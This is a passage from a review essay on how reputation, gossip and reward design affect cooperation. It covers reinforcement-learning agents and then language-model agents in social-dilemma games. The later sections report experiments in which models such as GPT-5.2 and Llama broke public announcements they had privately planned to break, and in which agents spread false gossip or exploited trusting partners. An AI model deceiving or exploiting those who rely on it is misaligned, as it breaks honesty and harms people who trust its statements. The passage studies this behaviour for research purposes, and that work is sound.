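We also can't tell from the experiment how much the intrinsic reward contributed, because the agents had it in both conditions. McKee and colleagues report that agents earned less from this reward than from the game itself, but its formula can only subtract points, so the comparison is little evidence of how strongly the reward influenced them.

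### Multiplying payoffs by reputation

A more recent method comes closer to a true trust term because the reward depends on what other agents think. It is called Learning with Reputation Reward, or LR2, and Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their 400 agents sit on a square grid, and each plays with its four neighbours. Each agent learns how to act and, separately, how to rate its neighbours from 0 to 1. An agent's reputation, P, is a running average of the ratings it receives, and its reward is

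game payoff × [β + (1 − β) × P].

Here β is the share of the payoff that an agent keeps regardless of what its neighbours think of it. It is unrelated to the β in Clean Up. With β = 1, the agent is purely self-interested. The agents learn to give ratings that improve their own payoffs, and they receive a penalty for disagreeing with other raters.

Suppose β is 0.6 and two cooperators get 1 each, while two defectors get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.3 and the cooperator loses 0.3. In one set of Ren and colleagues' runs, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors were below 0.1. With reputations of 0.75 and 0.05, a cooperator would keep 90 per cent of its payoff and a defector 62 per cent.

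| Neighbours who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.60 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.08 | 0 |

Defecting always yields the higher payoff, but cooperating yields the higher reward when at least three neighbours cooperate. This fits Ren and colleagues' observation that cooperation first declined, then survived in clusters, and spread from these once agents had learned to give defectors low ratings.

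The table below gives the share of agents that cooperated after training. The harder game has the payoffs above. In the milder game, a lone defector gets 1.1 and a lone cooperator loses 0.1.

| | Milder game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without reputations | 0% | 0% |
| Agents that see reputations but are rewarded only by the game | 95% | 0% |
| LR2 | 100% | 98% |

Information about reputations was therefore nearly enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect was small, but cooperation depended on the reputation reward when the temptation was larger. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that such a reward can help.

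But the result is fragile. In a slightly harsher game, where a lone cooperator loses 0.33, cooperation fell from 98 per cent with β = 0.5 to 82 per cent with β = 0.6 and 15 per cent with β = 0.7. The payoffs may partly explain this. With β = 0.7 and the same reputations as in the calculation above, defecting is slightly better even when all four neighbours cooperate (3.72 against 3.70).

Ren and colleagues also varied the population while keeping β at 0.6. Cooperation fell from 82 to 1 per cent when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. It fell to 35 per cent when a tenth of the agents ignored the reputation reward, and to zero when three tenths did.

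Learned ratings also did not clearly outperform fixed assessment rules. Image scoring produced 80 per cent cooperation in the same game. When Ren and colleagues raised the lone defector's payoff from 1.3 to 1.37, simple standing produced 37 per cent cooperation and LR2 produced 15 per cent, although LR2 still reached 92 per cent with β = 0.5.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in multiplying payoffs by reputation: a good reputation makes losses larger too. In the last row of the first LR2 table, an agent that cooperates with four defectors loses 1.08 if its reputation is 0.75, but only 0.74 if its reputation is 0.05. Early in training, when cooperators often meet defectors, the reward can therefore discourage the agents with the best reputations from cooperating. Adding a trust term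 of the form λ × P would avoid this, because a better reputation would always increase the reward.

### Learning from the game's payoffs alone

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, gives agents no reward for their reputations. Each agent keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It learns how to combine its ratings with those its neighbours pass on, how to revise them after playing with another agent, and how to act on them. During training, COOPER links the choice of action to the rating revised after the latest meeting. Training on the game's payoffs can then improve both the action and the rating together, which shortens the delay that makes reputations hard to learn about.

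The only addition to the game's payoffs is a penalty for ratings that differ from the average of the neighbours' ratings. The penalty encourages agents to agree about reputations, and Murase and Hilbe found such agreement essential to stable cooperation, but it doesn't reward agents for having a good reputation.

In one test, Song and colleagues put a single COOPER agent among nine agents that defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. Everyone started at 0, and each act of cooperation raised the partner's rating by 0.25. Without gossip, the agent would have to help a partner three times before getting anything back. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, it would lose 0.9 by doing so and gain 0.2 from each later exchange of favours, so it would need five exchanges to come out ahead. The COOPER agent learned to accept this early loss. When it had many connections, gossip spread its good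 reputation, and its partners began to cooperate with one another as well.

COOPER agents also learned to cooperate when all ten were learning together, whereas agents trained by a standard method without reputations ended up defecting. COOPER outperformed LR2, although Song and colleagues reduced what agents gave up by cooperating for that comparison because LR2 struggled in harder games. Cooperation fell when they removed gossip and never emerged when agents couldn't revise ratings after their own meetings.

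When every agent was connected to every other, the agents learned rules that tended to make them defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and cooperate with those they had defected against. Few people would call this trust, and it is almost the reverse of what the leading eight rules prescribe, though it may be a way of taking turns.

Lin and colleagues' reciprocity gradient deals with the delay more directly. The agent watches how others act and rate people, and builds a model of each one. It then uses the models to calculate how a small change in its action would affect its rating, how later partners would respond to the new rating, and how much it would gain or lose.

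Suppose an agent can give any amount between 0 and 1, with b = 3 and c = 1. If giving slightly more raises its rating by 0.8 times the increase, and a partner's later gift rises by 0.75 times the improvement in the rating, each extra unit it gives changes its total payoff by

−1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8.

The agent should therefore give more. If partners' responses were only 0.3 times the change in ratings, the result would be −0.28 and the agent should give less. An ordinary learner has to discover this by trying many different gifts and waiting for the results.

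The agent also learns which ratings to give others. In Lin and colleagues' main test, it played with one agent that never gave anything and another that gave more when its own and its partner's reputations were both good. The learner therefore gained both by being generous and by rating the cooperative agent highly. The learner reached 99 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark, while LR2 and a standard learning method ended up giving almost nothing, whatever the partner's reputation.

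Most of the population was fixed in this test, so the test shows that a self-interested agent can learn to fit into an established reputation system, not that a group of learners can create one. The result fell to 79 per cent of the benchmark when each donor met each recipient only once. In that case, the learner gave everyone the same rating, probably because it gained much less from influencing a partner it would not meet in the same roles again. In a simpler test against agents that used stern judging, a version of the method reached 93 to 95 per cent in populations of up to 30.

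### How patient a learner has to be

Geng, Chen and colleagues (September 2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when self-interested learners have a reason to keep cooperating. Suppose agents use image scoring and see a partner's reputation with probability q. An agent that helps now gives up c. In the next round, its reputation makes a difference of b if the partner can see it, so helping is worthwhile when δqb > c, or

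δq > c/b.

The condition δq > c/b combines Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, with the condition for the repeated donation game, δ > c/b. If b = 3 and c = 1, a learner with δ = 0.9 will keep helping if partners see its reputation more than 37 per cent of the time, while one with δ = 0.5 needs them to see it more than 67 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues found that all of the leading eight can also be stable if δ > c/b and agents can almost always see reputations.

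Learners will keep to a stable pattern once they reach it, but they may never reach it. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents easily met the condition, with δ = 0.99 and c/b = 0.2 when b was 5, but they still mostly defected. Geng and colleagues' simulated agents did move from constant defection to cooperation, including under stern judging.

It isn't clear why the two studies differ. Geng and colleagues show that agents that learn from small batches of experience change their behaviour more erratically, which can move a population out of defection. Their image-scoring simulation also gave agents an easier task than Anastassacos and colleagues did, because the agents always refused bad recipients and had to learn only whether to help good ones.

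Simulated agents can also cooperate because they have learned poorly. Geng and colleagues studied a one-shot donation game, where defection is always better, and found that a common type of learner can settle into cooperating most of the time. This can happen if the learner starts with optimistic estimates and tries random actions less than 1 − √(c/b) of the time, where b is what the recipient gains and c is what the donor gives up. With b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is 42 per cent. Experimenters who see agents cooperate should therefore check whether they also do so without reputations.

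### Whether learners need a trust term

The 2026 results show that learners don't always need a reward for reputation to cooperate. If they are patient enough and others respond to their reputations, the game's payoffs give them a reason to help. LR2's success in the harder game probably shows that a reputation reward can make cooperation easier to learn there, not that cooperation requires one.

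A trust term could be most useful early in training, before partners respond to reputations. Suppose observers use image scoring and an agent gets an immediate reward of λ whenever an observer approves of its action. The agent helps if λ + δqb > c, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit of being helped, q is the probability that helping now earns help later, and δ is the discount factor. Let c = 1 and b = 3. When partners ignore reputations, δqb is zero, so the agent helps only if λ is greater than 1. Once all partners respond to reputations, an agent with δ = 0.9 and q = 1 gains 2.7 in later help and no longer needs the trust term. Training agents with this reward and then removing it would test whether they keep cooperating.

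Learning from payoffs alone doesn't make an agent trustworthy. Song and colleagues' agent cooperated slightly less with partners who cooperated unconditionally. It stopped short of exploiting them fully only because doing so would have damaged its reputation. In a prisoner's dilemma, Lin and colleagues' learner sometimes exploited partners in good standing to get the temptation payoff of 5. Such agents value reputation only as a means to higher payoffs. Rewarding them for good ratings wouldn't make them honest when unobserved, but Anastassacos and colleagues' intrinsic reward might, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone sees what the agent does.

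How far these findings apply outside the laboratory is also uncertain. The populations are small, with 5 to 30 agents in most experiments and only three in Lin and colleagues' main test. LR2 is the exception with 400 agents, but most of them never meet. In most of the games, agents simply choose between helping and refusing. When Song and colleagues tried COOPER in a more complex game, where agents move around a grid collecting coins, cooperation improved only moderately.

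Another problem with adding a trust term is that developers can set rewards only for their own agents. In LR2, cooperation fell by more than half when a tenth of the agents ignored the reputation reward. A single COOPER agent got a group of defectors to cooperate, but Song and colleagues had programmed those defectors to reward a good reputation.

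## Reputation and cooperation among language-model agents

The agents in the previous section started out knowing nothing about their game and changed their behaviour as rewards came in. A language model can play from the first round, because the experimenter writes the rules, the payoffs and the player's goal into a prompt. The model doesn't change during the experiment, so if it behaves differently in later rounds, this is because the prompt now includes a record of earlier ones. These experiments therefore test dispositions that the model had already acquired from human writing and from later training, which may have rewarded it for pleasing users.

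The prompts tell the model to maximise its own points or long-run payoff, and none contains a trust term. If the model then keeps a promise at a loss, it may have a goal other than points, or it may have miscalculated which choice would earn the most. If it betrays everyone, it may only be following instructions, as an honest person will bluff at poker.

### Reputation compared with other remedies

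*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of getting self-interested agents to cooperate. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played one another in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets her price plus 2 and the other gets that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.

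Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw their last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in the last three rounds. A more detailed version of reputation also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved with others. Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates to it.

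Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on their actions. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1, less than the 2 it would have got by cooperating. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

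The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 100 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Reputation, richer records | 36 | 43 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| Reputation | 41 | 67 | 17 | 4 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 89 | 33 | 36 | 59 |
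| Mediation | 83 | 81 | 47 | 67 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 78 | 88 | 71 | 80 |

Without a remedy, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. Reputation helped much less than the other remedies, and in the traveler's dilemma it didn't help at all, even though it can make defection unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 now but can lose 1 in every later round, for an expected loss of up to 4 when the chance of another round is 0.8. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four remedies can support full cooperation at these settings.

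The score of 67 in the trust game may overstate the benefit of reputation. In this version, the two players' payoffs total 20 if the first player trusts and 8 if she doesn't, whatever the second player does. The score therefore measures how often models trusted, but not how often they honoured trust.

The comparison also favours contracts and mediation, which require somebody to enforce the payments or carry out the plan, whereas reputation requires only a record.

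In simulations where users switched to whichever models earned more, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached scores of 99 or 100. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this test for reputation, so their finding that competition makes these three remedies more effective doesn't cover reputation.

### Why richer records did not help

Records of whom a partner was dealing with gave the models more to read but did not reliably show who deserved a refusal. In theory, these richer records should help, because they show which refusals were justified. But Tewolde and colleagues' proof for them relies on a form of simple standing that requires the complete history, and the models saw only three rounds. For short histories, the proof relies on a cruder strategy that does not use the extra information.

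Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may also handle long histories badly. With the simpler records, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Something other than incentives therefore seems to have affected the models.

Another possible reason is that nobody gave the models an assessment rule, so each had to interpret the records on its own. Murase and Hilbe showed that cooperation breaks down when people's opinions of one another are unrelated.

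Evidence that people do better with such records is mixed. The records increased helping in Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels's experiment, but Tewolde and colleagues cite other work in which people relied mainly on what the recipient had done. Tewolde and colleagues also contrast their results with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and others, in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity. That experiment is a poor match for the reputation test because people in it were passing on help they had received, not rewarding someone with a good record.

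Oddly, models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. The timing of the rounds may explain this. All the players started together, so only first-round partners had no history. By the second round, a model might have met a defector or damaged its own record, and either could make it less cooperative with everyone. Adding new players halfway through would show whether models still cooperate more with a partner who has no history than with one who has a good record.

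The models reacted to bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. But in their written reasoning in the reputation condition, they hardly ever mentioned reciprocity, and in 58 per cent of cases they mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

### Gossip between strangers

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, replaced the record of past actions with gossip. Their agents played a donation game in which no pair met twice, and each agent alternated between donor and recipient. After each turn, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help. Each agent also wrote notes to itself about how to earn more.

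Zhu and colleagues first work out what purely self-interested agents would do. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, the agents never help, even if everyone can see every choice. If the game goes on forever but only the donor and recipient see each choice, the agents still don't help, because a refusal can't affect how later partners treat the donor. If the game goes on forever and everyone sees every choice, cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ ≥ c/b, the same condition as for two people who keep meeting.

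Gossip can support cooperation under this condition too, for instance if recipients tell the truth. But a recipient will never meet the donor again, so she gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about him. An outcome in which nobody ever helps also remains an equilibrium, so only an experiment can show whether language models will cooperate.

The table shows how often donors helped in the endless version of the game. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, while chat models usually answer directly. Zhu and colleagues assigned the models to these two groups.

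| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip had a large effect on every model. The lower figures are imprecise because each is an average of only five runs, and the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen are more than 20 percentage points. Although the game was endless in principle, each agent decided only four times whether to help, so the results show that models start out cooperating but not that they would continue for long.

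Zhu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even when it doesn't. The table alone is weak support for this, because two of the four chat models never helped without gossip either, and with gossip the two types averaged 87 and 85 per cent. Games with a known end provide better evidence. In those games, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, but some chat models helped often. Reasoning models also cooperated more as the discount factor rose.

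The games with a known end are also the closest these studies come to testing whether a model values a good reputation for its own sake. Hardly any model helped in these games without gossip, so the chat models that helped with gossip seem to have cared about what others would say. But they could still have been acting from self-interest, because helping early is profitable if other agents reward a good reputation until near the end, as in the finite games that Kreps and colleagues studied. Only an agent's last decision separates the two motives, because by then a good reputation can't bring the agent any more help.

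The agents also coped fairly well with cheats. When one agent always refused to help, the others helped it less as criticism of it accumulated. Zhu and colleagues then added two agents who never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. The ordinary agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted messages that didn't match.

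Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with an unexplained 0 or 1. Even when all the agents knew that 1 was good, several models cooperated less than they did with full gossip. A written verdict gives later donors an interpretation along with the facts, which may be one reason gossip worked better here than records did in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Another may be that all the agents in a group ran the same model, so they were likely to judge conduct in the same way.

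### Whether agents that lie lose trust

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that announce what they will do before they act. Groups of five played ten rounds of each of six games. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements and then chose its action. It then saw everyone's actions and rated each of the other agents from 1 (will "definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). When it planned the next round, it was shown the ratings it had given.

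In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol game, a bar is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In the other games they share a fishing lake, need at least one volunteer, contribute to a common pool, or depend on whoever makes the least effort. The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke, followed by the average trust rating, for groups in which all five agents used the same model.

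| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97%, 1.2 | 27%, 2.6 | 98%, 1.1 |
| El Farol | 49%, 2.8 | 37%, 3.5 | 99%, 1.1 |
| Shared lake | 74%, 2.2 | 54%, 2.3 | 10%, 4.3 |
| Volunteer | 29%, 2.2 | 62%, 1.7 | 66%, 1.7 |
| Common pool | 26%, 2.1 | 20%, 3.2 | 88%, 1.6 |
| Least effort | 15%, 3.7 | 0%, 5.0 | 25%, 3.7 |

No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest across the games. Where agents broke the most announcements, they had privately planned to do so in more than 90 per cent of cases. When GPT-5.2 broke announcements in the volunteer game, however, it had planned to do so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and it seems to have changed its decision after receiving the other agents' announcements.

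Groups that broke more announcements trusted one another less, with a correlation of about −0.87 across the 18 combinations in the table. Trust also recovered when conduct improved. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the common-pool game and 8 per cent in the last, while their average trust rating rose from 1.0 to 4.2. But these are averages for whole groups of identical agents, so they don't show whether a single liar in an honest group would lose trust.

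The ratings also don't always measure what people usually mean by trust. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned about 3 each, compared with the 2 they would have earned if everyone had ordered the expensive dish, yet they gave one another the lowest ratings in the table. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent with four GPT-5.2 agents, all five ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they were announcing their real choice, and ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 although none of the agents had become more cooperative. An agent with a trust term based on these ratings would be rewarded for announcing its selfish choices truthfully.

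Generosity may have affected the ratings in other games. By the end of the common-pool game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents both nearly always did what they had announced, but Claude agents contributed about 2 of their 5 tokens and GPT-5.2 agents contributed almost none. Over the whole game, Claude agents' average rating was about one point higher than that of GPT-5.2 agents.

Lying could be profitable in mixed groups. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Among GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 and they earned 2.37. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, which the other two models don't do. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though Llama could see each time that the others had broken their word. Whenever it ordered the cheap dish,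 it could have earned 3.8 more by ordering the expensive one.

When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents, however, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more. Llama's apparent gullibility therefore needs further testing.

### Prompts, familiar games and older models

The prompt may have encouraged some of the lying. In the planning stage, Shi and colleagues asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would announce, which suggests that the two might differ. Their first-round prompts call the final choice private and don't mention that the others will see it afterwards or that more rounds will follow, so an agent told to maximise its payout has little reason to be honest. This could explain why Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6 per cent in the second, after seeing that their choices became public. Shi and colleagues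 acknowledge that such changes may depend on the prompt rather than reflect strategic learning.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of one feature of their prompts, the information about the game's equilibria. It helped some weaker models but was not the main reason for cooperation. Neither this test nor the others shows what the models would do without an instruction to pursue their own interests. Removing that instruction would test their dispositions more directly.

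Models may also recognise the games. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, along with the advice to defect if the game is played once and cooperate if it is repeated. Tewolde and colleagues labelled the actions A0 and A1 and left out the games' names, but the payoffs are still recognisable. They suspect that the models did well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is common in training data. Shi and colleagues' rules name the El Farol bar. A model that repeats the standard answer to a famous problem may behave differently when a customer asks it to negotiate a delivery date.

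Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, and cooperation can change a lot between versions. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated about half the time in most games even without a remedy, whereas the newer models they tested hardly ever did. They also cite a 2025 study by Fontana and others, which found that earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.
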